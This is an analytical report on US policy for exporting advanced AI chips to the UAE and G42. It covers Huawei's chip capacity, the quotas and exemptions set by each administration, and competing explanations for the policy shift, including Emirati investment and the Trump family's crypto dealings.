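The substitution argument depends on whether Huawei has chips to sell abroad. Published estimates of its production vary several-fold, partly because they measure different things:

| Estimate | Basis | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Kessler, head of BIS | US government assessment of capacity | At most 200,000 | Not given |
| Gulf News | People describing Huawei's plans | 300,000 to 500,000 | About 700,000 |
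| McGuire, median case | High end of public estimates, with continued growth | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | Double the median | 800,000 | 2 million |

Kessler gave his figure to Congress in June 2025, according to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025) reported that Huawei's target for 2026 was 1.6 million dies. A die is the piece of silicon that does the computing, and Huawei puts two in its Ascend 910C and four in a planned successor. Huawei intended to make 100,000 of the successor, which would leave enough dies for 600,000 910Cs.

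*China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire 2025), an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, argued for keeping export controls. Its high-end scenario was deliberately generous to Huawei. The analysis cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could have up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it lacked the fast memory each one needs. The United States had restricted exports of that memory to China in December 2024. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's main Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, to stop being the bottleneck by the end of 2025, so the memory shortage probably mattered more in 2026.

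Huawei's exports were probably tiny in 2025, and none of these figures is an estimate of them. Kessler told Congress that "most or all" of Huawei's chips would go to companies in China. In December, McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and ran a data centre outside China with a large cluster of AI chips. In September 2026, Huawei still could not meet demand at home and was limiting supplies abroad, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Ukrainian technology outlet Компьютерное Обозрение in *Huawei заявила про дефіцит AI-чипів та прискорення випуску нових поколінь* (2026).

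McGuire calculated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best. Even if Huawei had exported 100,000 chips, a tenth of McGuire's median estimate of its 2026 output, they would have equalled about 20,000 GB300s, fewer than the 35,000 authorised for G42 alone. Replacing G42's 35,000 would take about 175,000 Ascend 910Cs, nearly as many as Kessler thought Huawei could make in 2025. Replacing 500,000 GB300s a year would take 2.5 million, more than McGuire's high estimate for 2026.

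These comparisons use theoretical performance. DeepSeek researchers found that the 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100 in practice, which would make replacement even harder.

Huawei's position may improve. Kessler warned Congress against taking "too much comfort" from the low figure, because China was investing heavily and catching up quickly. Huawei plans to release the Ascend 960 in 2027 and has explored sales in Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). McGuire expected the 960 to be Huawei's first chip more powerful than Nvidia's H200, but Nvidia's lead to grow to seventeen times by late 2027. By then, a buyer that needs only a modest system might accept a Huawei chip, but one planning to train frontier models would have much less reason to.

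### Whether refusal pushes buyers to Huawei

American pressure seems to have discouraged Malaysia from buying China's Ascend chips, at least for a time. In May 2025 a Malaysian minister announced that the country would be the first outside China to deploy the chips, but the government played down its involvement within days, Fortune (2025) reported. BIS had just warned that using them could break US law.

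Wang (2026) reported in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* that by September 2026 Malaysia was again considering the 910C, for a government cloud project worth about $494 million. The project was meant to keep national data under domestic control, and no one had announced a supplier. Malaysian buyers could still import Nvidia's chips without a licence then, so a US refusal to sell chips cannot explain their interest in Huawei. Some governments may want a Chinese supplier as insurance, regardless of US policy.

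The November halt is a better test of whether buyers will turn to Huawei, because it cut off some who had already ordered Nvidia servers, but it is too recent to show a result. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the new rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI, but companies with delayed projects may be waiting for a licence.

G42's decision to give up Chinese hardware suggests that offering American chips gives the US influence. But US officials got that concession by making supply conditional, and they might not have got it without conditions.

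American chips also only partly tie a buyer to the United States. CSIS advised US officials to ask what the Emirati government was doing to separate technology companies other than G42 from China. Just Security pointed out that MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company, had put more money into a Paris data centre built around the French AI developer Mistral, perhaps to keep an option outside both the American and Chinese systems.

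The UAE's need for newer chips is probably a stronger tie. Harithas cites an Epoch AI estimate that the performance of AI hardware has doubled every 1.9 years. At that rate, chips released in four years will be more than four times as powerful as today's. If relations broke down, the UAE could keep its chips, but its data centres would soon fall behind.

### How much computing would move to the Gulf

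The UAE would host relatively little computing power at first. Just Security estimates that the 35,000 GB300s authorised for G42 would fill a data centre of about 100 megawatts. At that rate, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE could hold 70,000 GB300s, the finished one-gigawatt cluster 350,000, and the whole five-gigawatt campus 1.75 million.

The United States had more than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity in early 2025. Harithas cited a SemiAnalysis forecast that ten or more gigawatt-scale campuses would open there within two years, and another forecast that put North America's planned capacity for 2027 at about four times that of Europe and the Middle East combined. Stargate UAE would be comparable to one of those campuses. The full Abu Dhabi campus would be comparable to five, which is large enough for the argument about leverage to matter in practice.

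The allowance of 500,000 chips a year reported in 2025 would equal 11% of the 4.5 million AI chips that McGuire assumed Nvidia would make that year, and 7% of the 6.75 million assumed for 2026. Sending these chips to the UAE would leave American companies with less computing if they are short of chips. If they instead lack the electricity to run more chips, a data centre in Abu Dhabi would add computing that would not otherwise exist. McGuire wrote in late 2025 that Nvidia could "barely keep up" with American demand, which supports the view that chips are what American companies lack. The UAE's promise to finance matching data centres in the United States would not solve that shortage.

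Even before the war with Iran, the Gulf's advantage in building data centres quickly was smaller than its supporters suggested. According to a model by two Just Security contributors, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took an average of about 22 months in the UAE and about two years in the United States. They calculated that building in the UAE would probably earn less than building in the United States if the war added six months, raised construction costs other than computing equipment by 10% and required annual insurance costing 0.5% of the investment.

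Chips in the UAE are vulnerable to physical attack. Data centres in Bahrain and the UAE were among the first targets of Iran's retaliation, and as of July 2026 Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March. Iran's Revolutionary Guard also threatened Stargate UAE in a video. American companies can limit the damage by keeping copies of their data and spare capacity elsewhere, but this means paying for some capacity twice.

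### What the two administrations agreed and disagreed on

The two administrations agreed on more than their rhetoric suggests. Officials in both wanted American technology to become the world's standard and Emirati companies to stop using Huawei equipment. Both also treated Chinese remote access to advanced chips as a danger. Biden officials wrote limits on it into Microsoft's licence, and the Trump administration imposed worldwide controls on it in November 2026. When it announced the controls, BIS said it wanted to promote American technology abroad while keeping sensitive technology from being exploited.

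The Biden and Trump administrations differed on how many AI chips to let China itself buy. On 8 December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of H200s to China, partly because it feared that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor, according to McGuire. In its January 2026 rule for these sales, the Bureau of Industry and Security capped shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the amount shipped for use in the United States. Smuggling H200s matters less if Chinese companies can buy them legally, but the administration still would not sell China the more powerful Blackwell chips planned for Abu Dhabi.

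The sharpest disagreement was over Huawei. The Biden administration's quotas made sense only if middle-tier countries had no good alternative to US chips for several years. Sacks thought they would soon have one. Kessler's testimony and the later shortage of Ascend chips support the Biden administration's view for 2025 and 2026. But the quotas ran through 2027, and data centres take years to plan, so officials in 2025 also had to guess what Huawei would be selling by the time new data centres opened.

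The administrations also disagreed about how much AI computing power should be located abroad. Biden officials accepted some but thought that too much would give away an American advantage, even if no chips reached China. Trump officials saw a large American-run campus in Abu Dhabi as an extension of American power. Whether the campus helps or harms US security depends on who controls it as well as on its size. Under the reported terms, American companies would own four-fifths of the chips and G42 would own the rest, so the Trump administration's view is more plausible for the American-owned chips than for G42's.

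## Competing explanations of why the policy changed

Why US officials chose to send AI chips to the UAE is a separate question from whether it was wise, because officials can make a sound decision for bad reasons or misjudge a risk in good faith. The reasons BIS published are incomplete evidence of its motives, since an agency is unlikely to publish a reason that would embarrass it.

Journalists, members of Congress and officials have offered six main explanations. Each predicts something about when access should have widened and on what terms:

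- G42's break with China reduced the risk. If so, access should have widened soon after G42 divested in early 2024, and the officials who had distrusted the company should have dropped their objections.
- Trump's advisers had a different theory of how to compete with China, which was to spread American technology quickly instead of rationing it. If so, policy should have changed with the president, and for other partners as well as the UAE.
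- The UAE paid for access by investing in the United States. Approvals should then have followed its pledges and stalled when the money was slow to arrive.
- Nvidia and the American cloud companies lobbied for the change. The terms should then suit those companies, in the UAE and elsewhere.
- Washington was rewarding a military partner. Access should then have widened after the UAE became a Major Defense Partner in September 2024 and after it helped in the 2026 war with Iran, and the change should cover military goods too.
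- Emirati investment in the Trump family's businesses swayed the decision. The change should then have come after the investments and favoured the investors' own companies over similar buyers.

Another view is that the policy changed less than it seems. According to this view, both administrations traded access to chips for the UAE siding with the United States, and they differed only in how much they asked for in return.

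The table rates how well each account fits the main steps. "Good" means the account predicts the step's direction and main terms, "partial" means it predicts some of them, and "poor" means the step is hard to reconcile with it. A dash means the account has little bearing on the step.

| Explanation | October 2023: licences required | 2024: security assurances | January 2025: quotas | May 2025: quotas dropped, agreement signed | July 2026: named buyers exempt |
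|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk from China | Good | Good | Partial | Poor | Poor |
| New theory of competition | – | – | Good | Good | Partial |
| Emirati investment | – | – | – | Good | Partial |
| Company pressure | Poor | Partial | Poor | Good | Partial |
| Military partnership | – | Partial | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Trump family's finances | – | – | – | Partial | Partial |
| Continuity: access for alignment | Partial | Good | Partial | Good | Partial |

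Four explanations are at least partly consistent with the policy changing in May 2025. Between January and May, a new president took office, the UAE pledged $1.4 trillion, technology executives pressed for looser rules, and Emirati investors put money into a Trump family company. Because these events happened so close together, the timing alone doesn't show which of them led to the change.

Two deadlines also help explain why the change came in mid-May. Exporters had to start complying with the diffusion rule on 15 May, and Trump was due in Abu Dhabi the same day. Two unnamed people told The New York Times that Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy, had called it vital to finish the chip agreement before the trip. The newspaper's September 2025 investigation, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Staff of The New York Times*, is the fullest account of the negotiations and draws on interviews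 with more than 75 people, many of them anonymous.

The terms, the treatment of other countries and the accounts of people involved are more useful for telling the explanations apart.

### G42's break with China

Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under Biden, has said on the record that he told Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, that the UAE could not share technology with both the United States and China. He recalled saying, "You're going to have to make a choice." G42 then began to divest from China, Microsoft invested in G42, and BIS licensed some chips for the UAE, so up to that point access did follow the break with China.

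G42's sale of its Chinese investments does not easily explain the size of the later increase in chip access. The company said in February 2024 that it was selling them, but the jump to a reported 500,000 chips a year came 15 months later. No known event at G42 in early 2025 explains the jump.

In May 2025, Hawkins and colleagues reported that some Pentagon officials still questioned whether G42 would fully separate from China. Unnamed officials told the New York Times that several members of the administration tried to block or toughen the agreement with the UAE. They wanted, but did not get, an advance guarantee that the UAE would cancel military exercises with China or stop sharing technology with Chinese companies.

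Something similar seems to have happened in July 2026. A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) cites a Politico report that career staff had warned of security risks and the White House had gone ahead anyway. The letter also quotes a Wall Street Journal report that intercepted communications had shown China planning to use its relationship with G42 to steal American technology. The letter does not date the intercepts, so they may predate the divestment.

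G42's divestment was probably necessary for the later steps, because Trump officials would have struggled to defend sending the newest Nvidia chips to a company that ran on Huawei equipment. But the divestment does not explain why the limit rose so far when it did.

### A different theory of competition

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wanted American chips in data centres worldwide. The New York Times reported that from late April 2025 he argued in meetings that sales to the Middle East should be effectively unlimited, with appropriate safeguards. The White House says he joined the chip negotiations only in May. On a podcast that month he asked whether Gulf countries would be the "piggy bank for American A.I. or for Chinese A.I."

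This explanation accounts for the Trump administration's decision to drop the quotas for every country, which the UAE's money and its ties to the Trump family do not. It fits the reported terms of the Abu Dhabi agreement, under which American companies would own most of the chips. It also explains the January 2025 quotas, since the Biden officials who wrote them believed the United States was far enough ahead to ration its chips.

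The Trump administration had not adopted Sacks's theory when it took office. David Feith, the senior director for technology on the National Security Council, was promoting an "America First" plan that would have restricted foreign access to the most advanced chips for at least a year. In early April, Trump fired Feith and five other council officials after meeting for about half an hour with Laura Loomer, a conservative activist. Loomer said her objection to Feith was partly about his father's political views and had nothing to do with chips.

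The Times concluded that Feith's firing turned the debate in the UAE's favour. If that is right, the May agreement depended partly on a dispute unrelated to the Gulf, and Trump's election alone did not make the agreement inevitable. Without the firing, the UAE's money and lobbying might have achieved less.

The theory fits later events less well. It predicts generous treatment for partners, yet in November 2026 BIS imposed new licence requirements on five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. It also does not explain why the UAE got an exemption in July 2026 and Saudi Arabia did not. The two countries' leading AI companies, G42 and Humain, had received identical chip allowances eight months earlier.

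Just Security expects both Israel and Saudi Arabia to ask for the UAE's new status, and doubts that the UAE can stay ahead of them. For AI chips, though, the comparison with Israel means little because Israel was already exempt from the 2023 licence requirement.

### Investment as the price

Sheikh Tahnoon visited Washington in March 2025, partly to ask for easier access to Nvidia's chips, and the UAE made its $1.4 trillion pledge during the trip. Hawkins and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that the pledge helped the UAE's case. Two months later, the White House announced the agreement along with the UAE's commitment to match its own data centres with American ones. The Commerce Department then reportedly held back approvals until it had pressed the UAE on its promises.

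The sequence of events is roughly what one would expect if the UAE were paying for access with investment. This explanation is also easier to check than most of the others, because the White House published the UAE's matching commitment as a term of the deal. The report that Commerce withheld approvals is weaker evidence, but withholding them would be odd if officials saw the investment only as a side benefit.

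Neither government has announced that the UAE offered any new money in July 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the UAE "reaffirmed" its earlier commitments, including the matching investments. The bureau did not make the chip exemption depend on how much the UAE had spent. Officials who wanted the UAE to fulfill a pledge would normally have kept that leverage, and Just Security found it striking that an administration so fond of bargaining had asked for so little.

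The investment explanation fits the July exemption better if the US was late in delivering its side of the 2025 bargain. The UAE would then have had no reason to offer more in return. By the summer of 2026, it had been waiting for more than a year and had announced only one batch of chips, and its leaders were increasingly frustrated with Washington. According to Just Security, officials probably wanted to get the investments moving again.

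Emirati investment in the US does little to explain policy before 2025. The main investment of 2024 went from the US to the UAE, when Microsoft put $1.5 billion into the Emirati company G42. Even in 2025, it is hard to tell whether Emirati money persuaded officials or gave those who already favoured the chip sale a good way to present it.

### Nvidia and the cloud companies

American companies wanted to sell and install more chips in the Gulf under both presidents, so their wishes alone cannot explain the policy change. Nvidia and Oracle criticized the diffusion rule in January 2025, but BIS issued it anyway. Either the companies' influence must have grown, or the new officials must have been more willing to agree with them.

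There is some evidence that the companies gained better access. During Sheikh Tahnoon's March visit, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella visited him at an Emirati compound near Washington, according to the New York Times. Nvidia's Jensen Huang joined by video. Hawkins and colleagues noted that when several executives urged the administration to drop some of Biden's controls, they made the same argument as Sacks, that China was catching up. They may have convinced Sacks, who came from the same industry, or he may have believed it already.

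The terms also suit the American companies. The Times reported that in early May 2025 officials received a proposal to raise the UAE's allowance from about 100,000 chips a year to 500,000. The American companies' share alone would be four times the UAE's entire earlier allowance. In July 2026 the American companies on BIS's list also got better terms than G42, whose exemption is temporary.

Freifeld reported that the July rule would create revenue for American technology companies. The companies gained more from knowing that officials would not hold up a large order than from reduced paperwork. BIS estimated in the Federal Register that the whole rule, including its provisions on military goods, would reduce licence applications by only about 50 a year.

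G42's share of the chips is harder to explain by lobbying from American companies. Nvidia profits no matter who buys its chips, but a cloud company such as Microsoft or Oracle might prefer that G42 rent computing from it rather than compete with it for customers. Lobbying by American companies also did not stop BIS from tightening the rules in South-East Asia in November 2026.

### The defence partnership and the war with Iran

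Military partnership does not seem to have driven chip policy all along. In January 2025, four months after Biden named the UAE a Major Defense Partner, BIS gave it a quota. The UAE's military ties also counted against it in the spring of 2025, when the Trump officials who opposed the agreement cited its exercises with China.

The explanation fits July 2026 much better. BIS cited both the UAE's defence status and its help in the war with Iran. The Jerusalem Post, summarising the Wall Street Journal, reported that Emirati officials had approached the White House directly after the war began and pointed to India, which had gained better trade terms after becoming a major defence partner in 2016.

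The rule's contents support this account. Much of it concerns drones, satellites and military equipment, which we would not expect if AI or pressure from cloud companies explained the change. BIS also made an exception to admit the UAE to its new country group. According to Freifeld, the UAE is the only country in that group outside the international arrangements for coordinating export controls. The exception looks more like a political reward than the result of a routine assessment.

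However, BIS justified the chip exemption separately, citing the May 2025 agreement. The war probably explains why the UAE got its upgrade in 2026 and why the upgrade covered much more than chips, but not why the approved buyers included OpenAI and Apple or why BIS expected G42 to become an American company.

### The Trump family's business with Sheikh Tahnoon

World Liberty Financial is a cryptocurrency company that Trump, Steve Witkoff and their sons launched in 2024. On 16 January 2025, three days after BIS issued the quotas and four days before Trump took office, two of Sheikh Tahnoon's lieutenants signed a contract to invest $500 million in the company for a 49% stake. Both also held senior positions at G42. The Wall Street Journal revealed the contract a year later, and World Liberty confirmed the transaction to Fortune (Weiss, 2026, *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s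 flagship crypto*).

The first instalment was $250 million, according to Bloomberg News' *Abu Dhabi royal bought stake in Trump's Crypto venture, WSJ reports* (2026). Of this, $187 million went to Trump family entities, and at least $31 million was due to go to entities linked to Witkoff's family. The Wall Street Journal based its account on company documents and unnamed sources.

The second transaction involved MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company, which Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs. In May 2025, Witkoff's son Zach announced that MGX would use World Liberty's digital currency, USD1, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. USD1 is a stablecoin, meaning its issuer aims to keep each coin worth one dollar. Buyers exchange dollars for coins, and the issuer invests the dollars in safe assets such as short-term US government debt.

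The Trump family was therefore not paid the $2 billion, but World Liberty benefited from the interest on it, which stablecoin issuers usually keep. Fortune (2025) put typical yields at around 4%, or about $80 million a year on $2 billion, for as long as Binance does not redeem the coins. The deal also gave World Liberty's new stablecoin its first very large user.

The two sides also shared staff. Fiacc Larkin, a G42 executive, became World Liberty's chief strategic adviser in January 2025, while the UAE was seeking chips for G42, according to the New York Times. The business relationship has continued. In August 2026, The Block's *UAE ‘spy sheikh’ takes 49% stake in Trump family’s bank venture* (2026) cited a Journal report that Sheikh Tahnoon and other investors held 49% of the company through which World Liberty was seeking a bank charter. A US banking regulator had given the bank preliminary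 approval a few weeks earlier.

#### What critics infer

Warren called the timing of the July 2026 rule "alarming". In her letter to Lutnick, she wrote that Emirati firms invested in World Liberty, Sheikh Tahnoon then asked US officials for chips, and the administration then gave G42 access without a licence. ChinaTechNews reported that she had already called the decision "corrupt" and, citing Trump's financial disclosure, put his own gain from the World Liberty deal at $263 million.

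Other Democrats have made similar arguments. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* counted at least ten policy actions that had benefited the UAE since the investment. Representatives Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks wrote to Lutnick in August 2026 to ask whether political influence had played a role, and Kamlager-Dove's office published the letter.

The count of ten actions is weak evidence of cause. The UAE had promised large investments and then helped in a war, so Washington would probably have granted it favours anyway.

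#### What the people involved say

A World Liberty spokesperson told Fortune that any claim linking the investment to the administration's decisions on chips was "100% false". The White House said that Trump's assets were in a trust managed by his children and that there were no conflicts of interest. The New York Times pointed out that Trump still benefits from the trust.

MGX said it chose USD1 after comparing several stablecoins on their suitability, the assets behind them and their record of following the law. As another reason for using USD1, World Liberty told senators that MGX would otherwise probably have paid in a foreign currency such as UAE dirhams, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee.

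Steve Witkoff's role is disputed. Federal ethics rules bar officials from taking part in matters that could benefit them or their relatives. The New York Times reported that he had argued for giving the UAE chips while his family's company, World Liberty, was arranging the MGX deal. Its sources included unnamed officials and text messages in which a G42 executive, Talal Al Kaissi, said a company official was seeking Witkoff's help with the Commerce Department. The White House said Witkoff was briefed on the chip talks but "did not participate", and disputed that the executive had asked him for help. World Liberty said in May 2025 that he was selling his entire stake, but a disclosure showed he still held some of it in August.

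Some officials also worried about Sacks, who was still working at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. Its early investors included an Abu Dhabi state fund that Sheikh Tahnoon now oversees. In March 2025 the White House counsel gave Sacks a waiver to work on AI policy, on the grounds that AI made up less than 2% of his personal holdings and less than 1% of Craft's. The White House said he had no financial interest in the chip deal. His interests were spread across the technology industry, so they are more relevant to the lobbying explanation than to the one about the Trump family's dealings with the UAE.

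#### What the evidence does and does not show

The Times found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one deal in return for the other. ChinaTechNews, carrying a CNBC report, noted that nothing in the July 2026 rule showed that the World Liberty dealings had influenced it. No official has said publicly that they did.

The order of events fits the critics' account, but the UAE had been asking for these chips since the Biden years, and other causes also made the change more likely. The terms are more suggestive of the critics' account than the timing is. G42 and MGX both received favourable treatment in July, and BIS gave no reason for promising to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX. The reason may be innocent, since MGX is a large investor in AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but BIS made no such promise about any other investor.

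Other facts count against the idea that the UAE simply bought the policy change. After the May 2025 agreement, G42 waited six months for an authorisation that was smaller than it had hoped and no larger than Humain's. The UAE also wanted American support for a chip factory run by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The Times reported that Witkoff and Sacks had both come to favour the plan, but the final agreement did not approve it. These setbacks do not rule out influence on top officials, because resistance from other officials may explain them.

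It is more plausible that the business ties only made the White House more receptive to Emirati requests, or less inclined to demand concessions. The officials who opposed the May agreement were most troubled by how little the White House was asking of Sheikh Tahnoon. Sacks gave a policy reason for asking so little, arguing that more demands could sink the deal and that negotiators could settle the security guarantees later. The public evidence does not show whether the family's finances also mattered. Just Security named investment and the war as likely motives, and wrote only that the ties "may also have helped".

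Commerce Department records could help narrow down the explanations. Warren has asked for any security risk analysis the department did before the July rule, and has asked whether the Defense, State or Energy departments objected. A serious analysis that found the risk acceptable would support the official account. If the department did no analysis, or the White House overrode it without giving a reason, the decision would look more like a political favour, though it could still have been a reward for the war.

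### Continuity between the administrations

The continuity view starts from Estevez's demand that the UAE choose between the United States and China. Biden officials used chips to pull G42 away from Huawei, and Trump officials used them to obtain investment and promises of closer alignment. Under both administrations, the UAE gained more access to chips when it moved closer to the United States, and officials made it wait for licences.

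This explanation fits the policy in 2024 and May 2025 well. It only partly fits the October 2023 rule, because the licence requirement gave officials leverage over the UAE but they introduced it to stop chips from leaking to China. The January 2025 quotas also fit only partly. BIS published what a company had to do to get more chips, which looks like an exchange of chips for compliance, but it also set a ceiling that companies could not lift by complying.

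The two administrations also sought concessions at different stages. Biden officials wanted G42 to give up Chinese hardware and investments before it received much in return. Trump officials announced the chips first and left the security terms for later. They regained some leverage by withholding licences during 2025, then gave up much of it in July 2026, when they let G42 import chips without a licence. They still have some leverage because G42's approval is temporary and BIS still requires licences for restricted uses and users.

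"Different prices" describes this pattern but doesn't explain why the UAE went from a quota of 50,000 H100s over three years to a reported 500,000 newer chips a year. Sacks's theory offers a reason to sell that many, and the UAE's pledges are what the US was promised in return. The continuity view will face another test by 6 April 2027, when G42's exemption expires. If that view is right, US officials will insist on a real transfer of ownership before renewing the exemption. If they renew it while Sheikh Tahnoon keeps control and the UAE offers nothing else, gratitude for the war or the Trump family's interests would become more likely explanations.
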